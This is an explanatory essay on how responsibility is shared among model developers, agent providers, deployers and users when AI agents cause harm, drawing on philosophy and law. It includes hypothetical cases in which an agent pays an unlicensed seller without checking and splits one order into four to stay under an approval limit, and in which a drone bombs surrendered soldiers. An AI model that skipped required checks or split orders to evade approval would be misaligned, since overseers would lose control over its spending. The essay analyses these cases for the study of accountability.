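# Distributed Responsibility for the Actions of AI Agents

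## What responsibility requires and who stands behind an AI agent

An AI agent is a computer system, built on an AI model, that pursues a goal over several steps and takes actions without a person approving each one. For example, an organisation can tell an agent to buy supplies, and the agent will search, compare, order and pay. It may also pass part of the task to other agents, which may belong to other firms. When something goes wrong in a chain like this, several people and organisations have usually contributed, along with one or more agents that chose their own steps. Distributed responsibility means spreading responsibility for one outcome over several parties by a stated rule.

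The older, simpler rule for ordinary tools is that whoever uses the tool answers for what happens. There are three competing positions on how far this rule still holds for AI agents. The first is that agents are tools like any others, and only people and organisations answer for them. The second is that an agent can itself bear responsibility, now or in some possible future form. The third is that agents are real but limited actors, which work within a set scope and can be stopped by humans, while the people and organisations around them share responsibility under a scheme designed in advance. All three positions use terms that philosophers and lawyers developed for human beings, and "responsible" has several meanings in that vocabulary.

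### Kinds of responsibility

Much of the writing on the subject starts from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who distinguished several senses of "responsibility" in the 1960s. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) applies four of them to AI systems: causal, moral, role and legal.

Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind. A party has it if something it did or failed to do was a cause of the outcome, even if it wasn't the main one. Objects can have it too, although nobody blames them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* gives the example of a faulty gasket, which can be responsible for a car's breakdown.

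Moral responsibility requires more than causing an outcome. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, a person flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion but don't seem to deserve blame for it. Porter and colleagues divide moral responsibility into two kinds. A party has to explain itself when it caused an outcome by its own choice and could have foreseen it. It deserves blame only if it also fell short of a duty or of the care that people owe one another. A surgeon who loses a patient in a risky operation owes the family an explanation but may deserve no blame.

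Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. A ship's captain, for example, is responsible for the safety of the ship. Porter and colleagues propose tests for whether a role is reasonable to assign. It should be clear, suit the situation, be achievable with the support available, and not clash with the holder's other duties. Expecting the person in a self-driving car to take over instantly fails the test of being achievable. They also hold that a machine can have tasks but not duties.

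Legal liability is exposure to a legal sanction. According to *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, the liable party may have to pay compensation, obey a legal order or face punishment.

Role responsibility mostly concerns what a party ought to do in the future, whereas blame and liability concern a harm that has already happened. The two are connected, since the captain who had charge of the ship must answer for the wreck, but the connection is looser than it seems. Someone who hires a car may have agreed to pay part of the repair costs even for an accident that was not their fault. In another case from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a customer slips in a shop and breaks a vase. Most people think he should pay something towards it, and one can think so without blaming him.

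The law also separates compensation from blame. In an ordinary negligence claim, the injured person must show that the other side owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused harm within the scope of that duty. Under strict liability, a party must compensate for harm without proof of fault. Under joint and several liability, the injured person can recover the whole loss from any one of several wrongdoers.

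Causing a harm is therefore only a first step towards blame or liability, though people easily assume that whoever caused a harm is also to blame or liable for it. Porter and colleagues cite an NHS England document on patient-safety investigations that advises investigators to avoid the word "cause" because people associate it with blame.

### The conditions for blame

Philosophers disagree about much of what responsibility requires, but most accounts share three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists. The person must have contributed causally to the outcome, must have been able to know and consider what might follow, and must have been in control, meaning free to act otherwise. Some accounts add intention. *Gone with the Wind*, a paper on contamination from genetically modified crops, gives a longer list that also includes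 wrongdoing and the capacity to act.

The everyday test for a cause is whether the harm would have happened without it. This test fails when two things were each enough to cause the harm. Porter and colleagues instead suggest the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test. Something is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that were together enough to produce the outcome, and the set would not have been enough without it.

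To illustrate the requirement of control, they imagine a crewless cargo ship that loses contact with its human operator on shore and switches to automatic steering. Salt has covered its cameras, the collision-avoidance system fails to classify a crewed vessel ahead in time, and several sailors die. The operator is not responsible for failing to send a steering signal, because the operator had no way to send one, but may be responsible for not raising an alarm if that was possible. The ship's owner had control over the condition of the cameras and could have maintained them.

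The accounts differ most on knowledge. Nearly everyone accepts "I could not have known" as an excuse, so foreseeability, meaning how far a party could have predicted the outcome when it acted, is important. The accounts disagree about people who did not know but might have. For example, a pilot might start her take-off unaware that the gust lock, a device that holds the control surfaces in place on a parked aircraft, is still on. On the view that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* calls strong internalism, she is to blame only if her ignorance goes back to an earlier moment when she did something she consciously believed was wrong, such as skipping a check. Such moments are rare or hard to establish, so defenders of this view accept that we should revise most of our everyday judgments of blame. Less demanding views require only that she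 could and should have known.

Intention often affects how much blame and what kind of blame a person deserves, more than whether they deserve any. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher P. F. Strawson pointed out that we resent an injury done maliciously in a way we would not resent the same injury done by accident. Criminal law generally requires a guilty state of mind, which may be intention, recklessness or knowledge, but a negligence claim does not.

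With an ordinary tool, these conditions usually identify a responsible person, and the tool itself is not a candidate. Müller (2020) observes in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that people already divide responsibility for a car. The maker is responsible for its technical safety, the driver for the driving, the mechanic for maintenance and the public authorities for the state of the roads. Suppose the brakes fail and the car hits a cyclist. The maker, the mechanic and the driver all contributed causally, since without any one of them the car would not have been on that road. But if the mechanic had refitted a brake line that he knew to be worn, and the driver had no warning, only the mechanic had both control and knowledge. If the driver had ignored a warning light for a week, the driver would share the blame.

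Complicated software can make this method hard to apply even when the machine has no goals. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports all played a part. One operator had grown used to cryptic error messages, most of them unrelated to patient safety, and tended to ignore them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, concluded that it was hard to blame a single person. Each person's mistake might not have been fatal without the mistakes of the others.

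### How an AI agent is put together

Most current AI agents are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text and produces more text in response to what it is given. The model cannot order anything by itself. Porter and colleagues note that such models can become "agentic" systems, able to complete complex goals over long periods, when they have access to tools or services. Ordinary software provides that access. It sends the model the user's goal, standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model's output may then contain a request in a fixed format, such as a search of a supplier database for syringes. The software runs the search, adds the results to the text and sends everything back to the model, which produces the next request. This loop continues until the model's output marks the task as finished or the software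 stops it.

This arrangement matters for responsibility because the parts do different things and may come from different firms. The model's output determines which step comes next. The surrounding software holds the passwords and payment details, and its developers can make it refuse a request or wait for a person's approval. Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes from earlier steps or tasks that the software feeds back to the model. An error in these notes can resurface weeks later. One of the tools may be another agent, with its own model, software and tools. A delegation chain is the sequence in which a task passes from a person to an agent, and then to other agents or people.

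Four parties stand behind a typical agent. The model developer trains the underlying model. The agent provider builds the agent around a model and offers it to others. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent in its own activities, and the user is the person who gives it a task. One company can hold several of these roles, as when a model developer sells its own agent. Each outside agent in the chain adds its own set of parties, although two competing agents may well run on the same developer's model.

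The words "agent" and "autonomous" are both ambiguous when applied to AI. *Beyond Personhood* (Dai 2024) quotes the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who define an agent as anything that represents how its surroundings are, has some specification of how they should be, and acts when the two do not match. A simple robot meets this definition. For an agent to be held responsible, List and Pettit add that it must face a choice between right and wrong, have the understanding and evidence to judge the options, and have the control to choose between them. A moral agent is a being that others can properly hold to moral duties and blame for breaking them, and an AI agent need not be one. In engineering, "autonomous" describes how far a system works without human control, and Müller notes that a system can have a good deal of this autonomy without raising any question of its responsibility.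 Porter and colleagues put an asterisk after the "decisions" and "actions" of a machine to distinguish them from a person's.

### An invented case: the syringes

In a hypothetical case, a hospital buyer tells a purchasing agent to restock syringes for under $20,000. The agent consults two supplier-search agents that belong to different outside firms. Both list the same unlicensed seller, and either listing alone would have led to the order. The purchasing agent pays without checking the seller's licence. The syringes are faulty and harm patients.

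The order would have gone through with either of the two listings alone. By the everyday test, then, neither search firm caused anything, which can hardly be right. The NESS test does better. The first listing, the buyer's instruction, the seller's offer and the unchecked payment were together enough to bring the syringes into the hospital, and without the listing the other three would not have been. The same holds for the second listing, so both are causes. *Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy* gives a human parallel in which two assassins independently shoot a mayor. Either bullet would have killed her, and each assassin is fully responsible for her death. But the assassins meant to kill, while the search firms presumably meant to sell a search service, so the parallel settles the firms' causal role but not whether they are to blame. The firms also had no common plan, so the philosopher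 Christopher Kutz's argument about the Allied bomber pilots over Dresden, none of whom made a difference alone, does not apply to them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, Kutz bases each pilot's accountability on the overlapping intentions with which they all took part.

The seller controlled what it offered and presumably knew that it had no licence. It may or may not have known that the syringes were faulty.

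The buyer started the process and wanted only syringes at a good price. She could have named approved suppliers in her instruction and, if the software allowed it, checked the order before payment. What she could foresee depends partly on what the hospital told her. If it had assured her that the agent checked licences, she had less reason to expect a licensing problem than if she had never asked.

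The hospital, as deployer, caused the harm in the sense that it let an agent spend money on medical equipment. It could have required a human signature, and it was well placed to foresee how bad equipment could harm patients. The agent provider wrote the software and could have made it withhold payment until a licence check was complete. The provider could have foreseen a purchase like this one if it advertised the agent to hospitals, but much less easily if it sold the agent for ordering stationery. Neither the hospital nor the provider intended any harm.

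The model developer is less directly connected to the order. Its model produced the request to pay, though another developer's model might have produced the same one. The developer may know that its models sometimes skip a check, but it could not have foreseen this order and had no control over the hospital's purchasing rules. Each search firm controlled its own listings and could have screened out unlicensed sellers. A firm that promises vetted suppliers has a duty to screen them, while one that offers raw search results may not. Either firm can be responsible without having known what the other would list.

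Who is to blame then depends largely on the dispute about knowledge. Perhaps only the seller ever thought about the licence. A strong internalist would look for an earlier moment when, for example, an engineer at the agent provider left out a licence check she believed she should include. If there was no such moment, the internalist would blame only the seller. If it is enough that a party could and should have known, the buyer, the hospital, the agent provider and both search firms may also be to blame.

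The purchasing agent itself has the clearest causal role, since it made the payment. It also had control, at least in the engineering sense, if checking the licence was one of the steps available to it. Whether a machine can know or intend anything in the way blame requires is disputed. If it cannot, and if each of the people behind it also fails to meet some condition for responsibility, then its part in the harm leaves what philosophers call a responsibility gap, where a harm seems to call for someone to answer for it but nobody meets the conditions for doing so.

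The patients can be compensated without waiting for any of this. Where strict liability applies, they do not have to prove that anyone was at fault. Where several parties are jointly and severally liable, the patients can collect the whole sum from whichever party has the money, and that party can then try to recover a share from the others.

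## Why frameworks built for tools fit AI agents badly

The rule that whoever uses a tool is responsible for what it does had problems before AI agents existed. It fit badly with large organisations, where many people contribute to one result, and with machines that learn. An agent that works through a chain of firms raises both problems and adds others.

### Many hands

The problem of many hands comes from the study of government. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) observed that because many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible for it. Thompson's *Designing Responsibility* (2017) extends the point to oil spills, bank failures and other disasters in large organisations. Looking for individuals to blame may lead to punishing some who could not have prevented the outcome, but blaming only the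 organisation treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent.

Thompson thinks individual blame can go further than most people suppose, because some common excuses are weak. One is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If that excused one person, it would excuse each of the others too, and nobody would be responsible. In the syringe case, each search firm could try this excuse by pointing to the other's listing. Ignorance is often a weak excuse too. An oil executive can be blamed even if he didn't foresee that a particular crew would skip a particular procedure, because he should have known that crews with strong incentives to finish quickly are likely to cut corners on safety. Even so, Thompson accepts that after everyone has received the blame they deserve, the total may still be far smaller than the harm.

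The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum brought the problem into computing in 1996. She described four barriers to accountability, which Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), including Nissenbaum herself, summarise. One is many hands. Another is the habit of treating bugs as unavoidable, which lets developers avoid responsibility for errors. A third is using the computer as a scapegoat, as if it were a moral actor. The last is ownership without liability, where the technology industry owns software but does not have to answer for it. All four could appear in the syringe case. For example, the agent provider could say that language models sometimes skip steps, and the hospital could say that the AI placed the order. But only many hands concerns the difficulty of working out who did what. The other three are excuses and privileges that better rules could remove.

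### Machines that nobody can predict

Learning machines seem to raise a deeper difficulty, because even a full account of who did what might leave nobody to blame. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the usual rule that a machine's operator is responsible for the results as long as the machine works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. The rule is fair because the operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, and so takes over control from the manufacturer. Even a candle has an unwritten manual, so someone who burns down the house with one is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.

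Matthias argued that neither the manufacturer nor the operator can be held responsible for some harms caused by learning machines. In one of his examples, the lifts in a tall office building learn from the movements of passengers. They leave an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, since the system had changed its own settings after installation. The wait was also not a defect in the ordinary sense, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. A proof that the lifts will eventually reach the shortest average waiting time does not rule out a wait like this one. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

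Matthias's argument moves too quickly from "nobody could predict this event" to "nobody is responsible". He concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. The argument also fits current AI agents only in part. Matthias was most worried about machines that keep learning in use, whereas the model inside an agent usually stays fixed while the agent works. Other parts of his argument apply to agents. Nobody can tell what a neural network will do by inspecting it, so developers have to infer this from tests. The agent's surroundings, including search results and its own stored notes, also shape its behaviour. Matthias also pointed out that software agents act beyond their creator's "observation horizon", so the creator may not hear of a fault until much later.

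Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, an act for which a human pilot would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame and rejects all three. The programmers may have warned the army of the risk, and an autonomous system can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer accepted a risk, as officers do when they fire artillery that may land off target. But an artillery shell does not choose its target, and the more the aircraft chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the officer. Blaming the machine fails too, because punishment requires something that can suffer in a way that moves us, and Sparrow expects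 no such machine in the foreseeable future.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy that their commanders do not fully control them, but not enough to be responsible for what they do. He also holds that a just war requires someone who can answer for each death, and he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

This conclusion does not easily apply to a purchasing agent. Few people think that buying syringes is permissible only if someone is to blame for every bad order. The argument also depends on a strong kind of autonomy. Sparrow accepts that if a weapon is merely unpredictable, the comparison with artillery may hold and the officer may remain responsible. A commander who sends a child soldier into battle may not control whom the child shoots, but he is certainly to blame for sending the child. Similarly, a person can be responsible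 for putting an agent to work without being responsible for each thing it does.

### What a gap leaves missing

It also matters what people want from a responsible party. Victims may want compensation, which *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (Danaher, 2016) argues is the easier problem. Strict liability or an insurance fund can compensate them. But many people also want a wrongdoer to be punished as they deserve. Danaher cites experiments by the psychologists Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley in which people tended to punish according to how blameworthy the offender was, even when they claimed to care more about deterrence.

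Danaher argues that as robots do more, they will cause more harm, and people will look for someone who deserves punishment. The robots lack the mental capacities that blame requires. Their makers will often have neither intended the harm nor been reckless or grossly negligent, and he thinks ordinary negligence is not enough to justify this kind of blame. When the makers do deserve some blame, each deserves only a little, because a large team shares it and no member controlled the final product. He concludes that people will want retribution and find no proper target for it.

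A strict believer in retribution could reply that there is no gap, since nobody who deserves punishment has escaped it. Danaher accepts this, but he worries that the mismatch between the punishment people want and what anyone deserves can lead them to pick a scapegoat. If the syringe seller has disappeared, the most likely scapegoat is the buyer, whose name is on the instruction, but people could also blame the agent. Danaher cites a study in which people held a delivery robot more responsible when it had more autonomy, and he warns that companies could design machines to attract blame that belongs to the company. He also considers making senior managers answer for the robots their companies release, as military commanders answer for their troops. Managers would at least be fairer targets if companies knew this rule in advance.

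More than blame and compensation can be missing. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four gaps. The table shows how each one applies to the syringes.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise with the syringes |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability gap | A person whom others can legitimately blame for the harm | Everyone involved has a good excuse for not expecting an unlicensed seller |
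| Moral accountability gap | People's ability to explain their actions and reasons to one another | The buyer cannot tell a patient why the hospital used this seller |
| Public accountability gap | An explanation that citizens can obtain from a public body | A public hospital cannot explain the order, because a private firm keeps the agent's workings secret |
| Active responsibility gap | The awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm | The provider's engineers assume that licence checks are the hospital's business |

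These gaps can occur separately. With a complete record of the agent's steps, the hospital might be able to explain the order and still find nobody to blame. The active responsibility gap opens before anything has gone wrong, so people have a chance to close it in time. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and companies produced culpability gaps long before machines could learn. In their view, AI creates new versions of the problem and adds opacity, which makes it harder to show that any one person had the necessary intention, foresight or control. Others deny that there is a new problem.

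### Less foresight and less control

AI agents strain or break the conditions for blame in at least six ways. A condition is strained if it still identifies responsible people, but with more difficulty or for less of the harm, and broken if it no longer identifies anyone. Some writers make the stronger claim, that agents break the old framework.

An agent chooses the means to its goal. *Agentic Accountability* (Bahidika, 2026) contrasts such an agent with a calculator, which gives an answer and leaves a person to decide what to do with it. The agent's freedom to choose weakens the knowledge condition, above all for the user. The buyer, for example, could not have foreseen that the agent would choose this seller.

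Matthias's rule about manuals, which divides responsibility between operator and manufacturer, gives no clear answer here. The agent bought syringes and stayed within the budget, so one could say that it worked as specified and the buyer is responsible. One could also say that an order for medical supplies obviously excludes unlicensed sellers, so the agent malfunctioned and the provider is responsible. The rule can't be used to choose between these readings if nobody specified whether the agent could buy from unlicensed sellers.

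The foreseeability condition is harder to meet with AI agents, but it can still be met. By Thompson's reasoning about the oil executive, the buyer and the provider did not need to foresee this particular seller if they should have known that an agent might order from a bad one. Statistics on an agent's performance also bear on blame, although Matthias dismissed them as an answer to the question of responsibility because a machine that nearly always performs well can still make errors. If a provider knows that its agent skips the licence check in three orders out of a hundred, it knows enough to warn the hospital or fix the agent.

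People already hand over a goal and leave the means to someone else whenever they hire an employee. But an employee who picks a bad supplier can be to blame for the choice. If an AI agent cannot be, leaving the choice to it means nobody is to blame, which makes an old problem with delegation worse.

An agent also acts before anyone reviews the step, which weakens the condition of control. When software only gives advice, a person can still catch a bad answer before it causes harm. When an agent pays a supplier, the money is gone before the buyer can check the payment. Machines such as Matthias's lifts have long acted without review. He argued that human supervision fails when the machine works too fast, has better information than the supervisor, or would cost too much to supervise. Sparrow expected armies to give up human approval for a similar reason, since a weapon that has to wait for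 approval may lose to one that doesn't.

Requiring human approval helps less than one might hope. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose display marks another aircraft as hostile. The pilot makes the final decision but relies on the computer for the facts. A hospital manager could be in the same position if all she sees is a message that reads "syringes, $18,400, supplier verified". She controls the payment but knows very little about what she is approving, so she meets the control condition for blame but may not meet the knowledge condition.

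This case, too, strains the framework but does not break it. The buyer has no control at the moment of payment, but someone decided earlier which payments would need approval. If the hospital could have required a signature for every new supplier and chose not to, it had control over the risk. With a lift or an autopilot, too, people make the important decisions before the machine starts.

### Combinations that nobody chose

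An AI agent can pick other agents while it is running. In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's example of an automated car, responsibility is already complicated: it may involve a driver, a carmaker, a company that supplies digital systems, another that supplies machine learning, data from other drivers, and several public agencies. But people at these organisations chose most of their partners before the car went on the road.

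There may be no such list for agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes an agent that has to write a financial report. The agent passes the search for company filings to a second agent, the extraction of figures to a third, and the analysis to a fourth. Shared communication protocols let agents find and use one another in this way. The paper is concerned more with large future networks than with today's agents. It warns that a group of agents may do harm that nobody could predict from the properties of its members, and that accountability will be hard to trace because many parties are involved.

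Suppose the purchasing agent in the syringe case found the two search agents by itself. Its provider left out a licence check because it expected search services to vet their sellers, and the search firms did no vetting because they expected buyers to do it. Each design would have been safe with a partner that checked the sellers. The hospital had never heard of the search firms, which did not know of each other either.

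This weakens every party's knowledge and control at once. It also undermines Thompson's answer to the problem of many hands. When no individual is to blame for a disaster, he asks who designed the organisation and who should have corrected its faults, and he wants named people to have that duty in future. But a chain that forms in seconds across several companies has no designer and may never form again. The closest older case is subcontracting, where a builder hires a firm that hires another, but there a person usually chose each subcontractor and could have asked about its work.

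This is the newest of the six strains, and "break" is accurate here in one respect, because there may be nobody responsible for choosing this particular combination. But people at the hospital or the provider allowed the agent to deal with any other agent it could find, when they could have limited it to an approved list. They can be to blame for that permission, just as the commander is to blame for sending the child.

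Steps that each look harmless can also add up to harm. Imagine that the hospital requires a signature for any order above $5,000. The agent places four orders of $4,800 with the same seller, and each goes through automatically. Nobody has approved spending $19,200 with an unknown company. Bahidika, who proposes sorting an agent's actions into tiers by how much oversight they need, calls this "tier laundering". Some philosophers add wrongdoing to the usual conditions for responsibility, and tier laundering makes that condition harder to meet. Each order followed the rules, so it is hard to say which one breached a duty. The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses harms built from harmless steps to argue for shared responsibility.

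This problem is old. Dishonest employees have always split invoices to stay under a limit, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe citizens who cannot find anyone to correct an official record because its errors built up from many small contributions. Now an agent can split an order even though nobody meant to avoid the limit. When one agent places all four orders, the case is easier than the usual problem of many hands, because the agent's software can add up the total. If four agents from different firms place them, perhaps none of the firms can see all four orders. The condition is harder to apply here, but it still holds, because the hospital can still be at fault for a rule that applies to orders one at a time.

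### Shared habits and missing owners

People and agents also adjust to each other. Matthias noted that the designer of a learning machine gives up some control to the machine's environment, which includes its users. An agent with a memory can produce a similar effect even if its model never changes. Suppose the buyer has accepted the cheapest offer every week for months. The agent's notes now record that she wants low prices and short summaries. Because the summaries leave out supplier details, she gets used to approving orders without them. By the time the bad syringes arrive, both she and the agent are in the habit of not checking the supplier, and each habit helped produce the other.

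People can defer to a machine in this way even when they have better information. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 passengers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two other warships nearby had identified the plane correctly. Their captains did not challenge the Vincennes, because they thought its advanced Aegis defence system gave its crew information that the other ships lacked.

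Mutual adjustment partly weakens the causal condition. The buyer and the agent both still count as causes of the order under the NESS test, but it becomes hard to say how much each contributed. It is also hard to find the moment of conscious wrongdoing that a strong internalist requires, since the buyer may never have decided to stop checking. The same difficulty can arise between two colleagues who have worked together for years.

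Finally, an agent may run with no identifiable owner. Suppose someone set up one of the search agents on a rented server, paid for a year in advance from an anonymous account, and then lost interest. That person may meet every condition for blame, since they started the agent, could have foreseen that it might list bad sellers, and could have switched it off. But the patients cannot find them. This strain prevents anyone from acting on a responsibility that exists. It does not weaken any of the conditions for blame, so strictly speaking it does not create a responsibility gap. Nissenbaum's ownership without liability is a different problem, because there everyone knows who the owner is.

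Landmines are an older example of something that can stay dangerous after its owner stops paying attention to it. Sparrow says that when armies use them, nobody takes responsibility for deciding who dies. But a mine stays where it is and can only explode, while an abandoned agent can keep making new deals with strangers for as long as its server runs. The patients' claim against the owner does "break", even though the owner is still to blame. They can now hope for compensation only from the parties they can name, including the hospital and the provider whose agent relied on listings from an unidentified source.

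## The view that AI agents are tools and people answer for them

On the tool view, only people and organisations answer for what AI agents do. Long chains, unreviewed payments and missing owners make it harder to find the person responsible for a harm, but holders of this view reply that this is no reason to hold the agents themselves responsible.

The simplest argument for this view works by elimination. In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (2020), the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argues that AI systems may act or decide in some sense but lack the capacities of a moral agent, so responsibility for the decisions people delegate to them stays with the people who develop and use them. He calls technology "a-responsible" because it can be neither responsible nor irresponsible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*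 (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, argues, much as Sparrow does, that there is no point in praising or punishing something that neither can affect.

Coeckelbergh points out that the tool view leaves open whether people can always take responsibility for what an AI system does, and which people should. If nobody behind the agent meets the conditions for blame, and the agent itself is ruled out, then no one can be blamed. The tool view therefore needs a further argument for holding a person responsible for a harm that they neither controlled nor foresaw when it happened.

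### Tracing the harm to an earlier decision

In everyday morality, people already trace blame for a harm back to an earlier choice, which philosophers call tracing. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he is to blame for the crash because he could have decided not to drive. Danaher notes in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that people do something similar with ordinary machines when they follow an error back to the designer or owner.

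The Cambridge chapter uses the case of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She had no control over the car at that moment and did not know a seizure was coming. But she knew one was possible, weighed the risk against her wish to drive, and got in. The chapter concludes that "those who take a risk are responsible for that risk".

Applied to AI agents, the argument has five steps:

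1. A person or organisation chooses to hand a task to an agent, which would not have done the task otherwise.
2. They know, or should know, that the agent will choose some of its own steps and that certain kinds of harm may follow.
3. By going ahead, they accept this risk, often on behalf of other people.
4. They may then lose control of the agent and knowledge of what it is doing. But this loss results from their own choice, so it does not excuse them.
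5. If a harm of the expected kind happens, responsibility for it traces back to the decision to delegate.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. The chapter argues that the user of a self-driving car cannot predict a particular accident but knows that such cars can hit cyclists. A user who doesn't know this has failed in a duty to find out. Likewise, anyone who lets software buy medical supplies should expect that it may buy bad ones.

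The comparison with the driver fits the hospital better than it fits the hospital's buyer. The driver knows her own condition and can choose not to drive, but the buyer may have had no say in which agent the hospital uses and may know little about its faults. Tracing the harm to the buyer's instruction is only the first step in assigning responsibility, because other people decided to give her the agent.

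### Porter's account of delegation

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, applies the argument to cases in which nobody was careless. In one of her examples, a well-run care home uses lifting robots that adapt to each resident and that its suppliers developed with physical therapists and specialists in ageing. One day a resident expresses his wishes in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the robot wrenches his shoulders and wrists. Porter accepts that people may lack both control and knowledge in such a case, but she denies that this creates a responsibility gap. In her view, taking part in the decision to delegate is enough to make people responsible, even if they lacked control and knowledge at the moment of the harm.

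People at several levels usually share in that decision. Porter calls the person who delegates on the spot, such as the care home manager or the hospital buyer, a low-level principal. High-level principals design the system, set its limits and approve it for its purpose. With the syringes, they would include people at the agent provider and probably some at the hospital. Low-level and high-level principals share responsibility, so the tool view does not require one person to take all the blame.

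Porter uses a distinction from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon to separate attributability from blame, both of which principals might share. A harm is attributable to someone if it gives others a basis for judging that person morally, but the person may not deserve blame for it. Principals deserve blame if they were negligent, if they weighed only the likelihood and severity of harm and left out moral values, or if the system's purpose did not justify the risk. Porter describes her account as morally strict. On this account, a hospital that used an unchecked purchasing agent only to save a few hours of office work might be to blame even if bad orders were rare. The same risk might be justified if the agent kept the wards supplied during a shortage.

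Attributability without blame gives the patients someone to question, though it may seem a poor substitute for what they want. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, by the philosopher Daniel Tigard, discusses the demand for answers as a way people locate responsibility. Although the hospital may be unable to explain why the agent chose this seller, it can explain why it let an agent choose sellers, and the patients can judge whether that reason was good enough.

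### The start button

Calderonio (2025) makes a simpler argument in *The Start Button Problem*. He imagines a fully automated car factory in which a person must press a button to begin each production cycle. In one cycle the robots build the car as designed, but in another they find a part missing, make a substitute from other parts, and produce a car that differs from the blueprint. Calderonio argues that the robots did not decide to adapt, since they only executed a program that provided for adaptation. He applies the same reasoning to a commander who activates an autonomous weapon. In his view, the commander's control lies in that single act, without which "nothing would have happened", and the commander can foresee that the weapon may make errors.

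One objection is that people respond to triggers too, as when an alarm clock wakes a sleeper. Calderonio answers that the sleeper can choose to stay in bed, while the factory cannot ignore the button. If a programmer added a rule that made the factory refuse some instructions at random, the refusals would carry out the programmer's will. Calderonio also argues that Sparrow's comparison between programmers and parents fails for users, because children outgrow their parents' control, while an AI system always needs someone to start it.

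Calderonio and Porter disagree about what links the person to the harm. Porter thinks the link is delegation. Calderonio thinks pressing a button is mere activation, because real delegation requires someone who can accept the task, and it normally passes some responsibility to them. So Porter allows that a future machine might take a small share of responsibility, as a human delegate sometimes does, while Calderonio rules this out unless someone builds machines that no longer need to be started.

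Pressing the start button does not establish as much responsibility as Calderonio wants. The person who pressed it was a cause of the outcome, but so was the engineer who wrote the program, and causing a harm is only the first condition for blame. The button press may also be far removed from the harm, since an agent can run on a schedule or start another agent. Calderonio is inclined to hold people responsible for effects that appear months or years later, but he admits that this fits badly with the usual categories of intent, fault and causation. He is also inconsistent about how much responsibility the operator bears. He grants that it may be too much to hold the operator entirely responsible for the altered car, yet he concludes that whoever presses the button assumes full responsibility for the output. The commander is blameworthy because he could expect errors, so the argument again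 depends on foreseeability.

### Denials that there is a gap

If tracing succeeds, many supposed responsibility gaps disappear, but the writers who reject the idea of a gap deny different things. Calderonio names Tigard and the philosopher Peter Königs among them. Tigard denies that the gap exists, as is plain from the title of his paper *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. Königs holds the milder view that if gaps do occur, we need not worry much about them. *Responsibility gaps and technology* locates the problem in how people think about responsibility rather than in advanced technology.

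The Cambridge chapter argues only that losing control of a machine need not create a responsibility gap. It concedes that there may be one when nobody could have foreseen the consequences. It does not count cases where someone is responsible but nobody can tell who, or how much, as gaps. A person who steps in chewing gum will probably never find out who dropped it, but whoever dropped it is still to blame. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, nearly 200 people died. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the ship was unstable to begin with. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to work out how much each had contributed. Much of what looks like a gap in a chain of agents may likewise be a lack of information about who is responsible and how much.

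The chapter also argues that a real gap might matter less than people fear. Blame helps prevent further harm, but a programmer can correct a faulty system even if no one is open to punishment. Blame also affirms the victim's dignity, but a funeral does that too. The point about prevention seems hasty, because people who will never have to answer for a failure have less reason to look for it or correct it.

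Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) argue in *Artificial agents* that the concept of a responsibility gap contradicts itself. They define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for something an artificial agent did, but no human being can be blamed. They reason that fitting blame gives people a reason to blame someone, and that nobody can have a reason to do the impossible. So whenever blame is fitting, it is possible to blame someone, and the two parts of the definition cannot both be true.

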